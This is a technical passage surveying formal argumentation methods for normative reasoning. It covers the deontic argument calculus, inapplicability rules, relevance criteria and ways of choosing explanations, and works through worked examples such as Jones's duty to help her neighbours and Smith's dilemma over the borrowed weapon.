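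Their proof gives a simple test for whether a duty is undisputed. An argument belongs to every stable extension exactly when each of its attackers relies on norms that conflict with one another or with the constraints. The agent can then answer any objection with a single reply that cites only facts and constraints, so it never has to defend one disputed norm by appealing to another.

The same paper proves a similar result about preferred extensions. A set of arguments is admissible if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. In the calculus, preferred and stable extensions coincide. This equivalence is useful because stability is a condition on every argument in the framework, including those irrelevant to the question, while admissibility allows an agent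 to defend one duty by citing a few arguments. Methods for selecting objections and replies make use of this.

### A calculus that records acceptance

In the methods described so far, the calculus produces the arguments and a separate procedure compares them. Arieli and colleagues combine the two in an annotated calculus, in which each argument carries one of three statuses: introduced, accepted or rejected. An argument counts as introduced when someone first derives it. Three further rules can change its status:

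- if nothing attacks an argument, accept it;
- if an accepted argument attacks it, reject it;
- if it has attackers and all of them are rejected, accept it.

In Wilma's case, no argument attacks the one that the two conference norms are jointly inapplicable, so the calculus accepts it. This argument attacks the argument against her promise, which the calculus then rejects. It also defeats every other objection to her promise, so she ought to attend one conference or the other.

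If the version allows both chaining and reasoning by cases, it also accepts the argument that she ought to apply for funding:

mᶠ, (m, s₁ ∨ s₂), (s₁, x), (s₂, x) ⇒ xᵒ

Without reasoning by cases, every argument for x has to start from one of the conference norms, and the calculus accepts none of these arguments. The arguments for attending the first conference and for attending the second keep the status "introduced", because each norm supports an attack on the other. Wilma is in a better position than Smith because her promise gives her an undisputed reason to do one thing or the other, while he has only the two conflicting norms.

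When a rule combines arguments, its conclusion normally takes the worst status among them, with "rejected" the worst and "accepted" the best. The inapplicability rule is an exception and resets a rejected status to "introduced". The reasons that produce Wilma's clash include both conference norms, so the argument that these norms are jointly inapplicable attacks the clash it is derived from. If that argument inherited the status "rejected" from the clash, the calculus would both accept and reject it.

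The paper proves that three conditions on an obligation are equivalent: it has an accepted argument, it has an argument in the grounded extension, and it follows from the norms that all maximal families share. Wilma's case has three such shared norms, the promise and the two about funding, while Smith's case has none. Contradictory obligations do not make everything obligatory, and a new norm can remove an existing duty.

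Arieli and colleagues prefer this strict form of scepticism for norms because it gives an agent uncontroversial grounds for action. The drawback is that the calculus can accept an argument only when all possible attackers are known. The number of attackers is finite if the knowledge base is finite, but it can grow very quickly as norms are added.

### A norm whose condition is not met

The calculus uses "inapplicable" in a narrow sense that excludes norms whose condition does not hold. At noon, there is no argument in the calculus against (n, l), the duty to have the lights on at night, even if ¬n is a fact. The inapplicability rule disqualifies a norm only if there is a clash, and a norm that yields no obligation does not clash with anything.

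Jones's norm (h, t) is another example. It stays in the maximal family although nothing triggers it. If she asks why she has no duty to tell, the calculus can show that the argument for telling depends on (⊤, h), but it cannot derive that her not going makes the norm about telling inapplicable.

Adding a rule that derives ¬(a, b) from the fact ¬a would give the expected answer at noon, but it would break the match with input/output logic, since (h, t) would be inapplicable while still belonging to the family. The rule would also cover only conditions that the agent knows to be false. If the agent does not know whether it is dark, it has no fact to which it can apply the rule.

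It seems better for a program to check conditions separately. For each norm that remains in an extension, it can test whether the condition follows from the facts or, with chaining, from the other obligations. It can then report "not met" or "not known" without changing the calculus. However, this part of the explanation is then a report on the search rather than an argument with its own reasons.

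### Violations and exceptions

Jones's duty to help raises the opposite problem. She has broken the norm (⊤, h), yet it is inapplicable in the calculus, in the sense that it can no longer guide her next step. The argument ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h) does not record the violation.

An exception can produce an argument of exactly the same form. Suppose drivers must keep right, (⊤, k), but must pull out to the left if there is an obstacle ahead, (o, ¬k). When there is an obstacle, the calculus derives

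oᶠ, (o, ¬k) ⇒ ¬(⊤, k)

which is the explanation one would hope for. It also derives the reverse, that the duty to keep right makes the exception inapplicable:

oᶠ, (⊤, k) ⇒ ¬(o, ¬k)

The calculus does not rank norms and has no principle that a more specific norm takes precedence, so the driver is in the same position as Smith. Adding ¬k as a constraint while the driver is on the left breaks the tie in favour of the exception, but it does so through the argument ¬kᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, k). A driver who has obeyed the traffic code would then get the same explanation as Jones, who has broken her duty.

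Van Berkel and Straßer think a good explanation should show which kind of conflict is involved, and they list this among the open problems for their method. One kind involves an exception, as in a rule against parking that exempts medical personnel. Another involves a contrary-to-duty obligation, as in a rule that you must not be late, but if you are, then by no more than ten minutes.

The extensions already provide part of the distinction. The driver's extension contains an argument for ¬kᵒ, since the exception requires him to pull out. Jones's extension contains no argument for ¬hᵒ, because no norm requires her to stay at home. A program could therefore look for an accepted duty to do the opposite of what the disqualified norm requires, and report an exception if it finds one and an unmet duty if it doesn't. This check would not show whether Jones is to blame, because the argument and the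 result would be the same if a flood had closed the road to her neighbours' house.

### When one duty leads to a disputed one

The inapplicability rule also casts doubt on some duties that other methods do not. Suppose Jones ought to help her neighbours, (⊤, h), and ought to tell them if she goes, (h, t). This time it is not settled whether she will go, and the neighbours have asked never to be phoned, so she also ought not to tell them, (⊤, ¬t). Van Berkel and Straßer discuss norms of this form, with no facts and no constraints, at the end of their 2022 paper.

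The three norms together make telling both obligatory and forbidden. Any two of them are consistent, so there are three maximal families:

| Maximal family | Obligations | Also an extension in default logic? |
|---|---|---|
| {(⊤, h), (h, t)} | h, t | yes |
| {(⊤, h), (⊤, ¬t)} | h, ¬t | yes |
| {(h, t), (⊤, ¬t)} | ¬t | no |

Because of the last family, the deontic argument calculus does not give Jones a sceptical duty to help. The responsible argument is

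(h, t), (⊤, ¬t) ⇒ ¬(⊤, h)

or, in words, the norm about helping may not count, because if Jones helped she would have to tell, and she ought not to tell.

In default logic the duty to help stands, and only the question of telling is open. Van Berkel and colleagues get this result with a calculus that replaces the constraint and inapplicability rules with a single rule:

aᶠ, ¬bᵒ ⇒ ¬(a, b)

Van Berkel and Sabatini prove that a set of reasons disqualifies a default (a, b) in this calculus exactly when it supports a ∧ ¬b, which is the default's condition together with the negation of its conclusion. Disqualifying (⊤, h) therefore requires reasons that support ¬h. The norms (h, t) and (⊤, ¬t) support only ¬t, and one could get from there to ¬h only by using (h, t) in reverse, to infer ¬h from ¬t. But (h, t) is not triggered unless Jones already accepts the duty to help, and in default logic an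 untriggered default cannot serve as a reason against anything.

ASPIC+, a widely used framework for building arguments from rules, gives the same result as default logic here when its rules represent norms. An argument for helping uses only (⊤, h), and no argument attacks it. Van Berkel and Straßer call this style of reasoning "greedier" than their own. In *Nonmonotonic Logic* (2025), Straßer uses the same word for the family of methods that includes Reiter's default logic, and treats "temperate" accumulation separately.

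There is a good case for keeping the duty to help. The norm (h, t) specifies what Jones must do if she goes, but it gives her no reason not to go. She can leave for her neighbours' house and decide about the phone call on the way. If awkward consequences were enough to put a duty in doubt, people could escape many duties by pointing to a further duty they would rather not have. The neighbours would also not accept the duty to phone as an explanation of why she need not help.

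Van Berkel and colleagues have a similar intuition about beliefs. Winter is a reason to believe that the hearth is lit and also that the window is shut, but a lit hearth is a reason to believe that the window is open. They hold that one should believe the hearth is lit and suspend judgement about the window. Under the 2022 rules, the doubt about the window could spread to the hearth.

Van Berkel and colleagues also object to a related result in versions of input/output logic that allow reasoning by cases. Their example is abstract, but the following medical case has the same form. A patient has either a bacterial or a viral infection, and nobody knows which. If it is bacterial, the doctor ought to give antibiotics, and if it is viral, she ought to isolate the patient. The patient is allergic to antibiotics, so the doctor ought not to give them in either case. In these versions of the logic,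 it follows that she ought to isolate the patient, because the norms make it obligatory to give antibiotics or isolate, and antibiotics are forbidden. But the ban on antibiotics is no evidence that the infection is viral. Van Berkel and colleagues call the outcome "rather strong", since a reasoner could justify it only by arguing backwards from the ban.

The case for doubting the duty to help starts from the fact that Jones cannot comply with all three norms. Each option violates exactly one: going and telling violates the neighbours' request, going without telling violates (h, t), and staying at home without telling violates (⊤, h). The knowledge base does not rank the norms. Default logic protects (⊤, h) only because it comes earlier in the chain, which does not make it more important.

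This argument is more persuasive when the stakes are different. Suppose a hospital ought to run a drug trial, must send patients' records to the sponsor if it does, and must never let those records leave the building. Few people would conclude that the trial should certainly go ahead and that the only question is what to do with the records. The hospital may have to give up the trial, and the calculus, unlike default logic, provides an argument for doing so.

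The two cases have the same form, so no rule based only on form can get both right. They differ in how much each norm matters and in whether the agent can acceptably set the later duty aside. Until a knowledge base records these differences, the more cautious verdict suits an agent that can ask a person about the conflict before it acts. For an agent that has to act alone, the default-logic verdict is better in Jones's case, because otherwise a conflict about a phone call could keep it from helping at all.

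## Irrelevant reasons inside a single argument

The argument against Wilma's promise attributes a clash between two other norms to the promise. Those norms at least concern the same conferences as the promise. The rules of the calculus also let a reasoner blame a norm about an entirely different subject for a clash, or cite such a norm in support of a duty. Every step of such an argument is valid, but one of its norms does not help establish the conclusion.

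### Jones's plants

Suppose Jones ought to water her plants, (⊤, w), as well as help her neighbours. She is staying at home, so ¬h is a constraint. Van Berkel and Straßer's 2022 rules allow the following derivation.

1. (⊤, h) ⇒ hᵒ, by detachment
2. (⊤, w) ⇒ wᵒ, by detachment
3. hᵒ, wᵒ ⇒ hᵒ, by a base-logic step, since h follows from h and w
4. (⊤, h), wᵒ ⇒ hᵒ, from lines 1 and 3 by cut
5. (⊤, h), (⊤, w) ⇒ hᵒ, from lines 2 and 4 by cut
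6. (⊤, h), (⊤, w), ¬hᶜ ⇒, by the constraint rule
7. (⊤, h), ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, w), by the inapplicability rule

The problem begins in line 3, where h is inferred from h and w. Classical logic allows this even though w contributes nothing. As a result, the duty to water the plants appears in line 5 as a reason for the duty to help. In line 7, the duty to water the plants is itself treated as inapplicable, supposedly because Jones ought to help her neighbours and her duties must be consistent with her staying at home.

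Fortunately, line 7 relies on (⊤, h), so the unassailable argument ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h) defeats it, and Jones ought to water her plants.

The verdict is right, but the agent has to find its explanation among many arguments that cite irrelevant norms. If Jones has ten unrelated duties like this one, there are 1,024 arguments of this kind for her duty to help, one for each subset of the irrelevant norms, and only one of them cites (⊤, h) alone. There are also 512 attacks like line 7 on each of the ten duties. Van Berkel gives an abstract derivation that uses the same base-logic step and proposes a remedy.

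### Minimal premises

He solves this with a rule that compares arguments with the same conclusion. If ∆ ⇒ Γ and ∆, ∆′ ⇒ Γ are both derivable, and ∆′ adds at least one reason, the longer argument is irrelevant and the agent discards it. The rule removes line 5, because (⊤, h) ⇒ hᵒ reaches the same conclusion with fewer reasons.

Van Berkel proves that the stable extensions of the remaining arguments still match the maximal families. The proof relies mainly on the fact that for every discarded argument, a shorter one remains that has the same conclusion, attacks the same targets and uses no new reasons. He also mentions that irrelevant arguments could instead be kept and marked as irrelevant. An agent could then tell a user what is wrong with an irrelevant objection, but he leaves this for later work.

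However, the rule does not remove line 7, because line 7 needs both of its reasons. Without (⊤, h), the constraint ¬hᶜ has no bearing on watering, and without the constraint, helping and watering are compatible. The superfluous norm was in line 6, and the inapplicability rule has since moved it from the reasons to the conclusion.

Minimality also depends on how the knowledge base is written. If it contains "it is night and it is raining" as a single fact, the argument for having the lights on must include the rain as well. Van Berkel accepts this deliberately, since an agent should cite only items in its knowledge base.

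The rule causes a more serious problem when reasons add up. Suppose each aunt's presence at the wedding gives the reluctant guest a norm in favour of going. The rule discards an argument that cites both norms because it is longer than an argument that cites one. If going is justified only because both aunts will be there, the agent loses the explanation it needs.

Grooters and Prakken (2016), in *Two Aspects of Relevance in Structured Argumentation*, raise a related objection for ASPIC+. The generalization that observations made in ideal circumstances are usually correct is stronger than the generalization that observations are usually correct. An argument from the stronger generalization needs an extra premise, that the circumstances were ideal, so requiring minimal premises would eliminate it in favour of the weaker argument. They therefore require minimality only within each deductive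 step, and show that under plausible assumptions this leaves the conclusions unchanged. The deontic argument calculus avoids this problem because norms also count as reasons. The two arguments would use different norms, so neither set of reasons would contain the other.

### Consistent premises

The reasons in line 7 clash, because Jones's duties cannot include helping and also be consistent with her staying at home. A second requirement, that the reasons in an argument must not clash, rules out line 7.

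*Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation* (Arieli, Borg and colleagues, 2021) explains that the usual definition of an argument in classical logic includes both requirements, but it uses a more general definition that drops them. In one of its examples, the premises are p, q, r and "not p or not q". The premises other than r are inconsistent together, so they imply anything, including ¬r, and the resulting argument attacks r even though r plays no part in the contradiction. One of the attack rules in the survey deals with this by using an argument that has no premises. This argument concludes that p, q and "not p or not q" are not all true, and it attacks every argument that uses all three.

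An agent can either refuse arguments with clashing reasons or admit them and keep an unanswerable reply to each. In Jones's case ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h) is such a reply, and in Wilma's case it is the argument that the two conference norms are jointly inapplicable. Refusing arguments with clashing reasons keeps the collection small, but the agent has to test every argument for consistency. If the agent admits them, it has a reply to give if somebody makes the bad argument.

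Together, minimality and consistency mean that a reasoner may single out a norm as inapplicable only from a clash in which every member is needed. The match with the maximal families still holds. If a norm lies outside a family, adding it causes a clash, which can be reduced until every member is needed. The reduced clash still contains the added norm, since the family has no clash of its own, so the family still supplies an argument against that norm. The argument against Wilma's promise relies on both conference norms, so the restriction also rules it out. Her promise then has no attackers, even without joint inapplicability.

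The test needs to cover the whole argument. In a concrete version of an example from Grooters and Prakken, one witness's statement is a reason to believe that a car was red, another's is a reason to believe that it was not, and a forecast is a reason to believe that it will rain. Classical logic allows a reasoner to derive "no rain" from "red" and "not red". Forbidding deductive steps from contradictory inputs does not prevent this, because the reasoner can still go from "red" to "red or no rain", and from that and "not red" to "no rain". The inputs to each step are consistent, but the argument as a whole still uses both witnesses' statements.

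Wu and Podlaszewski close this gap in ASPIC+ by requiring all the intermediate conclusions of an argument to be consistent with one another. According to Grooters and Prakken, this works when arguments have no priorities, but with priorities the agent can end up accepting inconsistent conclusions. They instead block the two-step route by not letting one deductive step feed into another, so a reasoner must draw each deductive conclusion in a single step. The deontic argument calculus has less need of this restriction, because a finished argument lists all the norms it used and a program can check them together. It is an open question whether this check would still be enough if norms had priorities.

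### Non-interference and crash resistance

Martin Caminada, Walter Carnielli and Paul Dunne proposed two general tests of whether a system keeps unrelated matters apart. Borg and Straßer, in *Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (2018), apply both tests to the main systems for building arguments. Two sets of information are disjoint if no atomic sentence, such as h or w, occurs in both.

- Non-interference: if S₂ is disjoint from S₁ and from φ, then φ follows from S₁ exactly when it follows from S₁ and S₂ together.
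- Crash resistance: no set is contaminating. A set that leaves some atomic sentences unused is contaminating if adding any disjoint set to it makes no difference to what follows.

"Follows" has its sceptical sense here.

Smith's dilemma shows how a system can fail both tests. Suppose he, too, has plants to water. On its own, (⊤, w) gives him a duty that nobody disputes. Now add the two norms about the weapon, with the original inapplicability rule and the grounded extension. The clash over the weapon yields

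(⊤, r), (⊤, p), ¬(r ∧ p)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, w)

To answer this attack, the agent must reject one of the weapon norms. But the arguments for rejecting them attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither. The duty to water the plants is then not in the extension either, although nothing about the plants has changed, so non-interference fails. The same attack works against any other duty Smith might have, so the dilemma is contaminating as far as duties are concerned. An agent that acted only on undisputed duties would stop doing anything.

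Stable extensions do not have this problem, since each of them accepts one weapon norm and with it an argument against the other. Grooters and Prakken find the same contrast in their own example, but they also report Caminada's discovery that the problem can occur under stable and preferred extensions. If a self-defeating argument attacks both sides of the original conflict, and nothing else attacks it, then neither side is acceptable and the stray attack goes unanswered.

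Borg and Straßer trace non-interference to a property of the underlying logic that they call pre-relevance. It requires that if φ follows from S₁ and S₂ together, and S₂ is disjoint from S₁ and φ, then φ follows from some part of S₁. The property allows unused premises, so the step from h and w to h satisfies it. Classical logic lacks the property only because contradictory premises imply everything. Line 7 would also violate it, because its reasons concern only helping and its conclusion concerns only watering.

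The attacks must meet a similar condition: if two disjoint bodies of information together produce an attack on an argument, one of them must produce an attack by itself. Adding reasons to an argument must also never remove a point at which others can attack it. Under these conditions, Borg and Straßer prove non-interference for grounded and preferred extensions, but their theorem does not cover stable extensions. If an unrelated argument that attacks itself leaves a system with no stable extension, every conclusion holds sceptically because no extension lacks it. This cannot happen in versions of the deontic argument calculus without throughput.

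Both tests check only vocabulary, so they are easy to state but coarse. The argument against Wilma's promise passes them because the promise and the conference norms mention the same conferences. A system could satisfy both postulates and still give her that argument as an objection.

### A different base logic

Neither minimal nor consistent premises can deal with Jones's odd duty to clear the path when it isn't snowing:

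¬hᶠ, (⊤, h), (snow, clear) ⇒ clearᵒ

All three reasons are necessary, and they do not clash as long as ¬h is a fact but not a constraint. Yet this breaks non-interference even for stable extensions, because the norm about snow gives no duty to clear the path on its own, but adding Jones's unrelated failure to help creates one.

The derivation depends on the classical principle that a contradiction implies everything, which relevance logics reject. Borg and Straßer show that the relevance logic RM has the pre-relevance property, so the argumentation systems they build on it satisfy non-interference without a separate check on the premises.

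If the deontic argument calculus used a relevance logic as its base logic, the theorems that connect it with input/output logic would have to be proved again. They cover many base logics, but van Berkel and Straßer assume throughout that a and ¬a together imply everything, which is not the case in relevance logics. Relevance logics also generally give up the inference from "a or b" and "not a" to b. If Wilma ought to attend one of the two conferences and ought not to attend the first, she could no longer conclude that she ought to attend the second.

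A logic that tolerates contradictions can also let an agent accept too many of them. Grooters and Prakken tried two such logics in ASPIC+, Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox and a system by Newton da Costa. In da Costa's system, the premises a, "if a then b" and "if a then not b" support both b and ¬b, but no argument against any of the three premises. So nothing attacks the arguments for b and ¬b, and the agent accepts a contradiction. Classical logic would produce the missing attacks, but by the same principles that produce the irrelevant ones.

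The change would also not solve the problem with Jones's plants. Relevance logics normally let a reasoner join h and w into "h and w" and then take h back out, and with cut, those two steps give line 3. Adding ¬h to the constraints whenever Jones can no longer help is a much simpler fix for the snow problem, and requiring minimal, consistent premises solves the plant problem.

### Post the letter or burn it

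Irrelevant matter can also appear in the conclusion. In Ross's example, the norm (⊤, post) supports the duty to post the letter, and a base-logic step then gives

(⊤, post) ⇒ (post ∨ burn)ᵒ

The argument has a single reason, which is necessary and consistent. It also passes the pre-relevance test, because the conclusion shares "post" with the norm. All the remedies so far examine the left side of the arrow, where this argument has no fault.

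Explicit reasons make the paradox somewhat less troubling. If a listener takes the "or" as permission to burn the letter, the argument shows that the only reason behind the statement is the norm to post the letter, which burning it would violate. But it would be better not to need this explanation.

Banning the step would go too far, since Smith's conclusion that he ought to return the weapon or prevent the crime has the same form, and its "or" is useful. Smith has a norm in favour of each alternative, whereas there is no reason to burn the letter. Giordani's *Reason-based Deontic Logic* develops a system that can express this difference.

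He represents what a reason supports as a set of possible states, those in which the agent does what the reason calls for. A basic reason is one the agent starts with. Combined reasons come from basic ones in two ways:

- if two reasons support compatible things, there is also a reason to do both;
- for any proposition, one can pool all the reasons that support something at least as specific, and the pool is itself a reason.

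A derivative reason is weaker. There is a derivative reason for whatever follows from something that a combined reason supports.

Suppose the possible states are that the sender posts the letter, burns it or does neither, and the only basic reason with any content supports posting. Pooling the reasons for "post or burn" gives only the reason to post, so the disjunction has a derivative reason but no combined one. In Smith's case, pooling the reasons for "return or prevent" gives one for each alternative. Together they cover exactly the disjunction, so he has a combined reason to do one or the other.

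The distinction also keeps a conflict between a and ¬a from spreading to an unrelated b through a ∨ b. Giordani lets agents combine reasons and then weaken the result, but not combine results they have already weakened. Wilma can still make her useful inference, because if a ∨ b is obligatory and there is a combined reason for ¬a, there is a derivative reason for b.

His logic still includes Ross's formula among the duties, because it defines something as obligatory if every reason can be strengthened into a reason for it, and both "post" and "post or burn" meet that definition. An agent explaining its duties can use the logic to decide which ones to mention. It can report duties that have combined reasons and leave out merely derivative ones unless somebody asks.

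Storing a weakened conclusion as a premise can also undermine the belief it came from. Borg and Straßer discuss an example from Makinson in which one default rule yields p and another yields ¬p from "p or q". The agent accepts p and therefore "p or q". The argument for ¬p starts from p, so it defeats itself. But if the agent adds "p or q" to its premises, the argument for ¬p no longer depends on p, and p becomes disputed. The labels guard against one form of this mistake, since an obligation never enters the knowledge base as a fact.

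### Equivalent contents

Giordani identifies what a reason supports with a set of states, so he cannot distinguish two descriptions of the same states. Helping the neighbours is logically equivalent to "helping them with the plants watered, or helping them with the plants dry". Under his axioms, any reason for the first is also a reason for the second, so the explanation again includes the irrelevant plants.

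A logic that separates such descriptions is hyperintensional, meaning it can treat two contents differently even though they are true in exactly the same situations. A crude way to get this effect is to ban any conclusion that mentions an atomic sentence absent from its reasons. The ban rejects the long description of helping, "post or burn", and line 7. Unfortunately, it also rejects Smith's disjunction, because each of his norms mentions only one of the alternatives.

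Distinguishing between equivalent contents also makes explanations depend on wording. If a drafter had written the norm about helping in the long form, the plants would count as part of its subject. The deontic argument calculus already works this way to the left of the arrow, where two norms with equivalent conclusions are separate reasons. To the right, any obligation can be replaced by an equivalent one. This works for an agent that has to explain itself, as long as it states each duty in the words of the norm that imposes it. Jones would then hear that she ought to help her neighbours, with no mention of her plants.

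## Choosing which objections, replies and facts to cite

Even when every argument cites only what it needs, an agent has to choose which arguments to present. A stable extension does not determine which ones, because every argument in the framework is either in the extension or attacked by it. Jones's extension contains the argument that she ought not to tell her neighbours she is coming, and an argument for each of the infinitely many weaker duties that follow from this one. If her knowledge base covers road traffic and tax, her extension includes arguments about those too.

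Fan and Toni (2015) argue in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* that an agent does not give a relevant explanation of an argument by citing the argument's membership in an acceptable set. They and several other groups have proposed stricter criteria, some for selecting arguments and others for selecting facts, norms or principles.

### Arguments that defend a duty

Fan and Toni's criterion rests on a relation of defence. An argument X defends an argument Y if

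- X is Y itself,
- X attacks an argument that attacks Y, or
- X defends an argument that defends Y.

A set of arguments is related admissible if it is admissible and all its members defend one particular member, the topic. Such a set is an explanation of its topic.

Their example is a visitor choosing where to stay in London. The student hall is cheap and quiet, the John Howard Hotel is neither, and the Ritz is quiet but expensive and fully booked. The argument for the hall faces two objections, "why not the John Howard?" and "why not the Ritz?". One reply is that neither hotel is cheap, which answers both objections. Another is that the John Howard is not quiet, and a third is that the Ritz is full. The visitor also knows that London has good public transport. An admissible set can include this fact because nobody disputes it, but it cannot be part of the explanation because it defends no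 argument other than itself.

Of the explanations that remain, Fan and Toni call the one with the fewest arguments minimal. Here it is "choose the hall, since neither hotel is cheap". "Choose the hall, since the John Howard is noisy and the Ritz is full" is longer but compact, meaning that no smaller part of it would still be an explanation. A verbose explanation, the longest kind, gives all three replies.

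A program finds these sets by building dispute trees. It puts the topic at the root and every attacker of the topic below it, gives each attacker one reply, and then repeats the process for each reply. If every attacker has a reply and no argument appears on both sides, the topic and the replies form an explanation. The smallest trees give the minimal explanations.

Van Berkel and Straßer apply the criterion to Smith's dilemma about the borrowed weapon. The argument for his duty to prevent the crime, (⊤, p) ⇒ pᵒ, faces the objection that his duty to return the weapon makes (⊤, p) inapplicable. The reply uses (⊤, p) to make (⊤, r), the norm to return the weapon, inapplicable. The argument for the duty and the reply form a related admissible set. The argument that Smith ought to return the weapon or prevent the crime is left out because it attacks nothing and so cannot defend his duty. The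 objection is not in the set either, although the reply makes little sense without it. Van Berkel and Straßer therefore also look up the attackers, and explain that the only counterargument to the duty relies on a norm that the reply shows to be inapplicable.

Smith can use the same method to explain why he ought to return the weapon, with the objection and the reply swapping roles. A related admissible set shows only that a duty is defensible, so an agent that offered Smith only one of these explanations would mislead him.

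### The plants again

Jones's duty to water her plants is a harder test. The natural explanation is (⊤, w) ⇒ wᵒ, but this argument is not admissible by itself because the stray argument (⊤, h), ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, w) attacks it. Jones needs a reply, and the obvious one is ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h). With this reply, her explanation must include the fact that her duty to help her neighbours is inapplicable.

It can get worse. The calculus also derives

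(⊤, w), ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h)

which is an equally effective reply to the stray argument. This gives a second explanation, in which Jones's duty to water the plants is a reason to disregard her duty to help. Both explanations contain two arguments, so counting arguments cannot decide between them.

Related admissibility selects whole arguments regardless of the reasons inside them, so an agent has to remove arguments with superfluous or clashing reasons before applying it. In the plant-watering example, minimality removes the reply with superfluous reasons, and consistency removes the attack with clashing reasons. Nothing then attacks the duty to water the plants, and the explanation no longer involves the neighbours.

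### Fewer arguments than a full defence

Admissibility can also require more arguments than are needed to accept a conclusion, as *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* shows with a dispute about whether to hold a conference online. Concerns about climate change count against meeting in person. Another argument counters those concerns but is also an objection to meeting in person, so the case for meeting in person fails whether or not anyone puts this argument forward. An admissible set has to settle whether the climate concerns stand, even though one can accept an online conference either way.

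*Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) distinguishes explanations that are sufficient for accepting an argument from those that are necessary. In the hotel example, the reply about price is sufficient but not necessary, because the other two replies together would also be sufficient. Smith's reply is necessary if we consider only the three arguments above, because no other argument among them answers the objection. An agent that cites only what is necessary would say nothing about the hotels, so this criterion works badly when a duty has several independent defences.

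Fan and Toni's first criterion also gives no explanation for an argument that belongs to no admissible set. Jones's argument for telling her neighbours is one, because nothing can answer ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h). Yet Jones could reasonably ask why she doesn't have to tell them. Fan and Toni's *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments* handles such cases in two ways, one based on arguments and the other on attacks. For Jones, an agent would naturally cite the unanswerable argument and the norm it attacks.

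### Explanations that survive new facts

In court, an explanation that is correct today may not be good enough, because the other side can bring new facts tomorrow. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, in *Stable Normative Explanations*, proposed in 2022 that an explanation should be able to withstand them. (Their use of "stable" has nothing to do with stable extensions.)

This work uses defeasible logic, a rule-based system in which some rules are stronger than others. A rule applies if its conditions hold, and its conclusion then stands if every rule for the opposite conclusion either has an unmet condition or loses to a stronger rule that applies. A set of facts is a stable explanation of a conclusion if the conclusion follows from those facts and still follows no matter which consistent facts anyone adds. The added facts must be ones that no rule could establish, since otherwise a party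 could assert what the rules are supposed to decide.

Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, a follow-up with almost the same title, express the idea in terms of arguments. An explanation is now a smallest set of arguments that makes the conclusion acceptable, and it is stable if it remains an explanation under every permitted addition of facts. Their example simplifies some rules on credit:

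- Nobody may engage in credit activities.
- Someone with a credit licence may engage in them.
- An employee may engage in them on behalf of a principal who has a licence.
- Someone who has been banned may not engage in them.
- An insolvent person is banned.

The second and third rules are stronger than the first, and the rule about banned people is stronger than both. Suppose Ana is insolvent. Her insolvency is a stable explanation of why she may not engage in credit activities, because neither her own licence nor her employer's can outweigh the ban. Ben has a licence, and nobody has mentioned insolvency. His licence explains why he may engage in credit activities, but the explanation is not stable, because discovering that he is insolvent would reverse the conclusion.

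Ben can make his case stable by proving that he is solvent, since nobody can then consistently add the opposite. Under the 2022 definition, the facts are the explanation, so he also cites his solvency. Under the 2023 definition, the smallest set of arguments still contains only his licence and the step from it to the conclusion. An agent that reported this set would omit his solvency, which is what makes the explanation stable. The 2023 version also treats every accepted conclusion as an obligation, so strictly speaking, Ben's licence would oblige him to engage in credit activities. The 2022 version avoids this with separate rules for permissions.

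The 2022 paper also covers facts about what other laws require or permit. Under Australian federal law, people may in some circumstances withhold information about a spent conviction, one old enough to be disregarded. This permission does not apply to disclosure to bodies that another law requires or permits to obtain information about people who work with children. Governatori and colleagues therefore also define a weaker property, calling a conclusion deontically stable if no further obligations or permissions of this kind would overturn it, even if ordinary facts could.

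Checking that an explanation is stable takes a lot of computation, because a program has to establish that no set of additional facts breaks it. With 20 undecided facts, each of which can be added as true, added as false or left out, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. A single set that breaks the explanation is enough to show that it is unstable, and a program can quickly verify that the set does so. Di Florio and colleagues state that checking stability is co-NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no method can solve every case quickly.

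A more basic limitation is that most everyday duties have exceptions, and an explanation is unstable as long as another exception might come to light. The driver's duty to keep right has no stable explanation until someone has ruled out every lorry, obstacle and police diversion. Requiring stability makes sense for a company that wants to know whether it can rely on a permission, but using it to decide what to tell a passenger would mostly add facts about things that haven't happened.

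### Facts that make the difference

Ciabattoni and colleagues select formulas rather than arguments. They use Åqvist's logics, in which b is obligatory given a if b holds in all the best worlds where a holds. A selection of facts and norms from the knowledge base minimally explains a conclusion if it implies the conclusion and no logically weaker selection does. For example, Austrian drivers must have their lights on in bad weather and in darkness, and must pay a toll on federal highways. The two norms about lights explain why drivers need lights in bad weather or darkness. Adding the toll norm would keep the inference valid but make the selection stronger than necessary.

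If a conclusion has several minimal explanations, its complete explanation joins them with "or". For instance, drivers may use low-beam headlights in poor visibility because the code permits them with fog lights or because it permits them without fog lights.

Ciabattoni and colleagues use a "detached ought" to let an ordinary fact trigger an obligation. The norm's condition must be true but not inevitable, and it must be possible both to comply with the obligation and to violate it. A company that has processed data unlawfully can explain its duty to erase the data by citing the norm on unlawful processing, the fact that the processing was unlawful, and the possibilities the definition requires. Under a further definition, a detached duty no longer holds if a more specific permission overrides it.

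For questions of the form "why this rather than that?", they look for the facts that make the difference. Fact C rather than fact D explains why someone is obliged to do A rather than permitted to do B if three conditions hold:

- the knowledge base yields a duty to do A, detached from C;
- nobody can do both A and B;
- the knowledge base permits B given D, but D is either not known to hold or more general than C.

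A similar definition, with obligation and permission exchanged, explains why someone is permitted to do one thing rather than obliged to do another.

Austrian law bans vehicles longer than 12 metres, but allows them to exceed the limit by up to 500 mm if aerodynamic devices account for the excess. Suppose all that is known about a lorry is that it is longer than 12 metres. Then its owner may not drive it because it is too long, rather than because it is slightly too long due to such a device. If the lorry is instead known to exceed the limit by 300 mm because of such a device, that fact explains why the owner may drive it. The fact that the lorry is longer than 12 metres does not count against this explanation, because it is more general.

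The criterion also works for Jones. Her staying at home, rather than her going, explains why she ought not to tell her neighbours. This explanation is shorter than any made of arguments and is probably close to what a person would say. But it leaves out the norms that connect going or staying with telling, so it helps only someone who already knows those norms.

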